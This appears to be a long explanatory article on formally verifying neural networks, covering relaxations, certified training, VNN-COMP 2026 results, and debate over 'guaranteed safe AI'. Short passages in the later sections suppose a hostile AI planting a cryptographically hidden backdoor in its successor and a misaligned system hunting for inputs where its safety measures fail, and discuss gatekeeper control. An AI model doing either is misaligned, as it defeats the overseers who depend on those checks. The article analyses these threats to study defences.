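A verifier with a tighter relaxation needs fewer splits. Many verifiers used looser versions of the triangle relaxation to save time. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested how much verifiers can gain while relaxing each ReLU separately. They used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the tightest such relaxation exactly on image classifiers. This did little to close the gap between the size of image change that verifiers could prove harmless and the size that attacks needed to alter the label. For h, the limit of relaxing each ReLU separately is 0.75.

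Relaxing A and B together solves this problem. As x increases, the outputs of A and B move from (0, 0) to (½, 0) and then to (1, ½). Every point on this path satisfies A − 2B ≤ ½, so a verifier that adds this inequality gets the correct limit without a split. Such inequalities are called cutting planes, and α,β-CROWN uses them. But finding the tightest joint constraints for a whole hidden layer would give the exact maximum of any network with one hidden layer, which is NP-hard to compute.

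Switching to a different network that computes the same function does not always get around the barrier either. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2024) proved in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that for some functions of several inputs, no ReLU network gets exact limits from relaxations of single ReLUs. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2026) showed in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that joint relaxations also give limits that are too loose for some networks, however many ReLUs and layers they capture perfectly. Verifiers can restore exactness by adding specially designed ReLUs to the network or by dividing up the input region, but neither remedy can be fast for every network unless P = NP.

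### Training for verifiability

For functions of one input, rewriting the network can help a great deal. This network computes the same function as h:

ReLU(½ − ReLU(x − ½) − ReLU(½ − x))

The inner ReLUs never output less than 0, so the outer total is at most ½. Interval bounds now give the true maximum immediately. The difficulty of a proof therefore depends on the network's weights as well as the function it computes. ReluSplitter, a tool that Ladner and colleagues describe, produces harder tests for verifiers by making stable ReLUs unstable without changing that function.

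Certified training aims to produce networks that are easy to verify. It typically includes a verifier's bound in the training loss, so that training favours networks with tight bounds. Ladner and colleagues give results for two such networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, where every colour value may change by up to 2/255 of its range. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, had 1,000 seconds for each image.

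| | Smaller network | Wider network |
|---|---|---|
| Original images classified correctly | 83.54% | 85.37% |
| Correct label proved for every allowed change | 66.04% | 60.28% |
| Verifier ran out of time | 6.58% | 14.33% |

Ordinary training gives accuracies above 95% on these photographs, so training networks that can be verified sacrifices substantial accuracy. If the allowed change is 8/255, the smaller architecture classifies only 57.19% of the original images correctly and is proven robust on 35.49%. The timeouts also make it uncertain which of the two networks is more robust. If every case that timed out were safe, the wider network would be robust on 74.6% of images and the smaller one on 72.6%, which would reverse their order.

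### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The verification competition VNN-COMP has run every year since 2020. Its 2025 edition had 8 teams, 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In 2026, 13 tools competed on 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit.

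The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 instances, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108, and PyRAT came third with 2,679. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry that looks for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without splits, still settled 1,551, or 46%.

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
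|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | the ten properties from 2017 | 186 of 186 |
| Networks that encode 3SAT formulas | 100 to 35,000 | no input satisfies the formula | 100 of 100 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | changes to between one and all 150,528 input values do not alter the label | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | small changes do not alter the label | 160 of 200 |
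| Certified-training networks | not listed | small changes do not alter the label | 38 of 60 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | changes of up to 1/255 do not alter the label | 123 of 200 |

Three tools settled all the ACAS Xu instances within the limit of 116 seconds each. Four tools settled all the 3SAT instances, even though those instances use essentially the construction from the hardness proof. The formulas have at most 100 variables, which is too few for exponential growth to stop the verifiers.

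The 94% success rate applies to the benchmarks, not to neural networks in general, because the people who propose a benchmark choose its properties and time limits. Some also leave out easier cases, such as the CIFAR-100 images that plain CROWN can verify.

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has over a thousand times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved all of the VGG-16 properties. Transformers contain more kinds of nonlinear operation, which are harder to bound tightly than ReLUs. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances. But the benchmark's proposers warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers, because they removed most instances with counterexamples.

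### Language models

VGG-16 was the largest network in the competition. Proofs involving language models cover only parts of the system. One benchmark tests whether a classifier still recognises a sentence, such as a user's question about whether they are talking to a robot, after rewording. Two tools settled all 1,080 instances. But a separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proofs cover only the 128-hidden-unit classifier that takes this list as input.

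Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, verify components that researchers use to interpret language models. One of these is the sparse autoencoder, a network that reconstructs the values inside a model from a small number of features with readable labels. They verify that the reconstruction error stays below some number δ throughout a region of internal values around a sentence. For layer 1 of GPT-2, they proved a δ below 1, but this guarantee is weak because paraphrasing a sentence can change the model's own values by about as much. At layer 6, training for verifiability cut the smallest δ they could prove by about 90%.

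Ladner and Althoff also verified replacement networks of this kind for Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion parameters. These results don't combine into a proof about a whole model, because verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". They construct the region for a layer from the values they observed for sample paraphrases, instead of proving which values can reach it. At layer 6 of GPT-2, this region is about five times too small to link the proofs of neighbouring layers.

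Other work has similar limits. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies the behaviour of attention heads in BERT-tiny, a very small language model, over sets of paraphrases. *BlockCert* (2025) bounds how much selected parts of TinyLlama can amplify a change to their input, but explicitly does not claim a guarantee that covers every input to a real language model.

### Statistical guarantees

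Sampling works for a network of any size, because the tester only has to run it. If n random inputs all pass a test, the tester can be 95% confident that at most about 3/n of inputs drawn in the same way would fail. For a million inputs, that bound is about three in a million.

Such a guarantee bounds how often failures occur but, unlike a proof, does not rule them out. Three more ReLUs could add a spike to h that is one unit high and a billionth of a unit wide. The network would then be unsafe, but a test of a million random inputs would miss the spike more than 99.9% of the time. An attacker who knew where the spike was could exploit it every time. The guarantee also no longer applies if the inputs in use come from a different distribution than the test inputs.

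Some competition tools offer results of this kind. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, can use conformal prediction, which derives probabilistic bounds from sample runs and scales better to large networks than its proof methods. SobolBox estimates the range of the output by sampling and optimisation. Its developer describes its "safe" verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". Two of its answers on a benchmark of image generators were penalised as incorrect.

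More testing does not turn such an estimate into a proof unless the tests cover every input. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a sound verifier that can only run a language model must, in the worst case, run it a number of times proportional to the number of possible texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens.

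### Real numbers and rounded numbers

The proofs for h treat numbers as exact, but a deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of each operation. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. The same network can therefore give slightly different outputs on different hardware or software. Requiring h to stay at or below 0.6 leaves a margin of 0.1, far more than the rounding errors in such a small network, but a limit of exactly 0.5 would leave no margin.

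Verifiers also round numbers. Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic in Reluplex because exact fractions are usually at least ten times slower. They measured the accumulated error after every 5,000 simplex steps and rebuilt the equations if it exceeded 10⁻⁶, but acknowledged that this does not guarantee soundness. PyRAT's developers say their tool remains sound under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor.

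Rounding also complicated scoring in the competition. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by a small tolerance, so the organisers could count both tools as correct when one proved a property and the other refuted it. Since 2026, a counterexample can overturn another tool's proof only if its input meets the constraints exactly and its output breaks the condition with no tolerance. The output is computed with a fixed version of standard software. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline results, though now reproducible, still depend on the software that runs the network.

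Verifiers can also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools, including α,β-CROWN, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The organisers eventually want to require proofs of safety that a separate program can check. Checking these proofs would catch errors in the verifier, but a proof about real numbers would still not cover rounding in the deployed network.

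## Does the result rule out guaranteed safe AI?

A proof about a collision-avoidance network covers a small range of values for each of five inputs. But some researchers want guarantees for AI systems that act in the open world and may be more capable than people. Whether NP-completeness is an obstacle depends on what they want to prove and which part of the system the proof is about.

### The proposals

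In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose that powerful AI should run only as proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a formal specification. People would write the specification with AI's help, and AI would write the code and the proof. Secure hardware would check the proofs and run only programs that have a valid one. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the deployed programs "will generally not be neural networks", because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover the algorithms that the verified code carries out.

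*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines a broader family of approaches, each with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification, assuming the world model is right. For a self-driving car, the world model might cover other road users, the weather and the car's own parts, and the specification might be a ranked list of driving rules.

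They grade each part by how much safety it would provide: world models from 0 to 5, specifications from 0 to 7 and verifiers from 0 to 10. These are some of the verifier levels:

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 1 | ad hoc tests |
| 4 | an automated search for failures that uses only inputs and outputs |
| 6 | a search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 8 | a search with a known limit on how much it has left uncovered |
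| 9 | a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, which can be 0 |
| 10 | the same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

A strong guarantee needs level 8 or above.

Neither paper mentions NP-hardness, though Tegmark and Omohundro note that the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, and Dalrymple and colleagues list formal verification "at scale" among the difficult problems. Dalrymple and colleagues almost certainly knew of the theorem, since one of them, Clark Barrett, helped prove it in 2017. Their formal definition also doesn't require a complete verifier. The verifier may return a range for the system's safety score instead of an exact value, and may even run forever while its estimates improve.

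Dalrymple led an attempt to build such a system at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, through a programme called Safeguarded AI. ARIA has since cancelled the part of the programme that was to develop a general-purpose workflow for producing AI with guarantees. Dalrymple told ARIA (2025) that many of the AI capabilities the work needed would probably arrive soon without a dedicated team. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, the agency moved £18 million from this work to software tools. It also came to think that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper (a component that only lets through outputs the verifier has approved) was less likely, and shifted its focus to making society more resilient. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA says it expects the first applications to be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. ARIA made these changes because of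 the speed of AI progress and international politics, not because of complexity theory.

### The argument from hardness

The case against such guarantees can take the form of two premises, an intermediate conclusion, a third premise and a final conclusion:

1. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard.
2. P ≠ NP.
3. So no polynomial-time verifier is sound and complete for all networks.
4. A guarantee for advanced AI needs such a verifier, applied to the AI's own network.
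5. So guarantees for advanced AI cannot scale.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2 by the definition of NP-hardness. Step 1 is a theorem, and most computer scientists believe step 2.

The dispute is therefore about step 4, which is a claim about engineering. It assumes that the verifier must handle every network and may never answer "unknown". It also assumes that developers can't choose an easier design, that the proof has to be about the network, and that the verifier has to find the proof quickly by itself. The argument fails if any of these assumptions is false.

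### Agarwal's trilemma

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, the fullest recent version of the argument, Agarwal (2026) argues that no procedure for certifying AI systems can be sound, complete and tractable (able to finish in polynomial time), although any two of these are possible together. Reluplex is not tractable, verifiers that rely on quick bounds are not complete, and a procedure that approves every system with a high enough benchmark score is not sound.

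By Agarwal's first theorem, no sound and complete procedure can be tractable. For ReLU networks, the argument repeats steps 1 to 3. For architectures that can simulate any computer program, Agarwal uses Rice's theorem, by which no program can decide, for every other program, whether what it computes has a given non-trivial property. But as Agarwal notes, deployed language models have limited context windows and finite precision, so this second argument does not apply to them.

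The second theorem says that a sound and tractable procedure cannot be complete, and Agarwal claims that it would hold even if P = NP. The proof starts from the fact that a fast verifier can run a system on only finitely many inputs. Two systems may agree on all of these and differ elsewhere. In Agarwal's example, a system takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. An aligned system with a threshold of 0.04 and a misaligned one with a threshold of 0.06 differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06, so a tester who tries no input in that range can't tell them apart.

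A verifier that reads θ and compares it with 0.05 is sound, complete and fast, which contradicts the theorem. Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself, but the proof assumes that the verifier has access only to outputs. Real verifiers read the weights, so they can use interval bounds to cover infinitely many inputs without running the network on any of them. The claim about P = NP also fails, at least for ReLU networks with linear conditions. If P = NP, a polynomial-time method would settle all these problems exactly, even though each allows infinitely many inputs.

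Agarwal also reports an experiment on a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units. The property to prove was that the output is at least 0.5 whenever both inputs are between 0.5 and 1. Interval bounds proved it for 49% of that square of inputs but not for 64%, and for the whole square they gave a lower bound on the output of only 0.0002. Agarwal presents this as the gap that the second theorem predicts, but interval bounds are often this loose. The 32 units divide the plane into at most 529 regions, so a complete verifier could settle the question with at most 529 small linear programs. The property may not hold on the whole square, since the network reached only 95% accuracy on a grid of test points.

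The second theorem applies to an auditor who can run a system but not inspect it, such as an outside tester who has only interface access. For a developer who has the weights, only the first theorem applies, and it rules out guarantees only if step 4 is true.

### Worst-case networks and worst-case inputs

Step 3 covers all networks, including those that encode logical formulas, but a developer needs to verify one trained network, which may be much easier. Competition results give some support for this, since verifiers settle most of the benchmark problems. But no theorem shows that trained networks are easy to verify, and Soltanalian's result shows that slight random noise does not make every network easy to verify.

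Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that the worst case matters more as AI becomes more capable, because a powerful system with the wrong goals would look for rare situations in which its safety measures fail, "effectively turning every deployment into a worst-case scenario". This is a good reason to want guarantees that cover every input. But Yao's argument concerns worst-case inputs, while the hardness theorem concerns worst-case networks. A network can have a rare, dangerous input and still be easy to verify. The network with a very narrow spike in the earlier example has only five ReLUs, so a complete verifier can find the spike by checking at most 32 activation patterns.

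The two kinds of worst case can coincide if an adversary builds the network. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that someone could give a model a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing what triggers it. A hostile AI that helped train its successor might do the same. Developers could protect themselves by rejecting every network their verifier can't prove safe.

### Verifiers that may answer "unknown"

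Such a policy needs a sound verifier but not a complete one. If the verifier returns "unknown" for a safe network, the developer loses time or a useful product, but this doesn't lead anyone to deploy an unsafe system. The developer can retrain the network, allow a smaller range of inputs or try a tighter relaxation. Level 9 on the scale of Dalrymple and colleagues requires only a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, so an incomplete verifier can be enough. Agarwal accepts that sound and fast verification is possible within a limited range of inputs, and asks developers to state exactly what their guarantees cover.

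A verifier's answer can be sound but useless. For example, it can report that the probability of failure is at most 1, which is always true. If it can't prove a tighter bound for any capable system, developers must either give up on guarantees or deploy none of these systems.

Current tools are far from producing useful bounds for whole frontier models. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses α,β-CROWN to find circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour, with provable guarantees. The paper says that verification is still limited for state-of-the-art models, but that its method should apply more widely as verifiers improve. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) says that worst-case guarantees are generally difficult to obtain because of scale and because they need assumptions about the environment. It describes probabilistic guarantees as more feasible,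 but hard to combine across systems that mix AI with ordinary software. No one has shown that sound bounds will stay useful as networks grow, but NP-hardness does not imply that they must become useless.

### Systems built to be verified

Ordinary software verification faces a similar limit, because no program can decide for every other program whether it will eventually stop. Omohundro argues that this doesn't make verification hopeless, since engineers can design their programs to be verifiable and don't need to verify arbitrary ones. The seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, has a formal proof of its properties, although Tegmark and Omohundro say that it took a "gargantuan effort".

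The same reply works against step 4, but making an AI verifiable may make it less capable. Certified training already lowers accuracy on small photographs, and replacing a network with verified code could reduce capability further. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls this replacement "a form of capability reduction" if an AI can turn only some of its knowledge into verified code. Its example is a physicist, who can usually write a program to steer a rocket but not one that recognises their mother the way they do.

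Tegmark and Omohundro expect no such loss. They argue that neural networks are powerful because they learn well, and that once a network has found a good algorithm, ordinary code can run it just as efficiently. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, doubts that hand-written or AI-written software will outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Bollig argues that if engineers could specify precisely what a correct output is, they probably wouldn't need a neural network.

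The disagreement is partly about what networks contain. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark predicts that most of the trillion or so parameters in a large language model store facts, and only a small part stores algorithms. If so, developers could move the facts into a database and verify only the algorithms. But if recognising a face takes millions of weights that nobody can summarise, code extracted from the network would be as hard to verify as the network itself.

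### Proofs about code or about outputs

Tegmark's talk describes a small case of extraction. Tegmark and Ziming Liu trained a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step, to add binary numbers. An automated tool then extracted the algorithm the network had learned and wrote it in Python. They used the verification language Dafny to prove that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including those not in the training data.

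If the code replaces the network, nobody has to verify the network. If the network stays in use, the proof covers it only if someone also proves that the network and the code always agree, which is another network verification problem. Binary addition is also an easy case, because people already knew the algorithm and the specification.

A gatekeeper is another way to avoid verifying the network. A verifier checks each of the AI's outputs before it takes effect. Dalrymple and colleagues write that this can provide a guarantee "even if the AI system remains uninterpretable". One of their examples is a language model that translates programs from C to Rust. The verifier has to show that each Rust program does the same as the C original and lacks certain security flaws. It doesn't have to prove anything about the language model, which may produce bad translations as long as the verifier rejects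 them.

Checking one output can still be difficult, since comparing two arbitrary programs is undecidable. But the gatekeeper can require the AI to supply a proof with each output and reject any output without one. Developers can also approve a system for only a limited time, which Dalrymple and colleagues suggest would make verification easier.

This reply works only if the AI can act solely through the gatekeeper and everything the gatekeeper approves has safe effects. Both conditions seem achievable for a program translator with no other access to the world. They are much harder to meet for a system that gives advice, because the effects depend on what people do with the advice, so the world model would have to cover human behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest representing a person by a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for all of them, but a set wide enough to be realistic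 may rule out most useful advice.

### AI that searches for proofs

Finding a proof can be very hard even when checking it is easy. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a Metamath proof checker that is about 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the proof's length. People would need to trust only the checker and the specification, so a powerful but untrusted AI could search for the proof.

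They also expect AI to shorten the search by dividing proofs into parts. If a proof has two independent parts of 20 binary symbols each, searching for them separately takes at most about 2 million tries, while searching for the whole proof at once could take about a trillion.

Progress since 2023 supports their optimism about proof search. As described earlier, models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, and Lean can check versions of both proofs. An AI that can do this could plausibly prove many properties of software that people have found too laborious to verify.

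But success in mathematics doesn't show that every safe network has a proof short enough to find. Tegmark and Omohundro use Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, it can be violated. For a machine with finitely many states, this means that every true safety property has a proof, but the proof may consist of checking every state. If NP ≠ coNP, no proof system has short proofs for all safe networks, however intelligent the prover is. The prover could instead look for a different network or program that does the same job and has a short proof. The reply is therefore strongest when developers are free to change the design.

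### Objections that would survive P = NP

Some objections would remain even if verification were fast. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) raise one based on a logical proof. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, and trusted if people assume that it is safe. They then construct a program that queries the system about whether the program itself will stop, and runs forever if the answer is yes. A safe system can't answer yes, because the answer would be false, so the program stops. People who trust the system can follow this proof, but the system can never give the correct answer. By their strict definition, it therefore falls short of general intelligence. They note that looser definitions could avoid the conflict and still be useful in practice.

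Other objections concern the world model and the specification. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing Python programs, argues that AI models with even a few billion parameters are far too large for formal tools. Hatfield-Dodds also objects that even if a verifier were instant, its proof would be relative to a world model, and people would still have to establish that the world model matches reality. Proofs about a collision-avoidance network, for example, offer no protection if a faulty sensor reports the wrong distance. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent that effort studying the threats directly.

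The problem is worse where the science is incomplete. Tegmark and Omohundro want biochemical design systems to produce only designs that are provably safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds says that meeting a similar demand for DNA synthesis machines would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Critics add that nobody can measure a human body precisely enough to start a simulation of it, and that a buyer can't easily tell whether a physical machine matches the one in the proof.

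Omohundro replies that the known laws of physics already cover everyday conditions, and that engineers have formal models of many materials and devices. He aims to secure software, cryptography and hardware against attacks by AI, and he says designers can choose systems whose safety they can prove. But Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic without data about human cells. They propose including uncertainty in the guarantee. If the world model has at most a 0.01% chance of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers 1,000 steps supports about 90% confidence in safety. This calculation requires a trustworthy estimate of the chance of error at each step.

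Writing the specification is no easier. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition in which an action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and an alternative action would have led to a better one. Someone still has to choose the default and put a value on every outcome. Dalrymple and colleagues say that using the definition in a complex world model would be, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

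Defenders of guaranteed safe AI say critics misstate the proposals when they demand simulations of whole human bodies. They have a point, because Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with narrower goals, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A synthesiser could do this by checking each order against a list of forbidden sequences. But the same paper also proposes an AI that verifies whether a sequence's risk of harmful applications is below a set limit. That would require a model of how new sequences affect living things, and the critics' objection applies fully to such a model.
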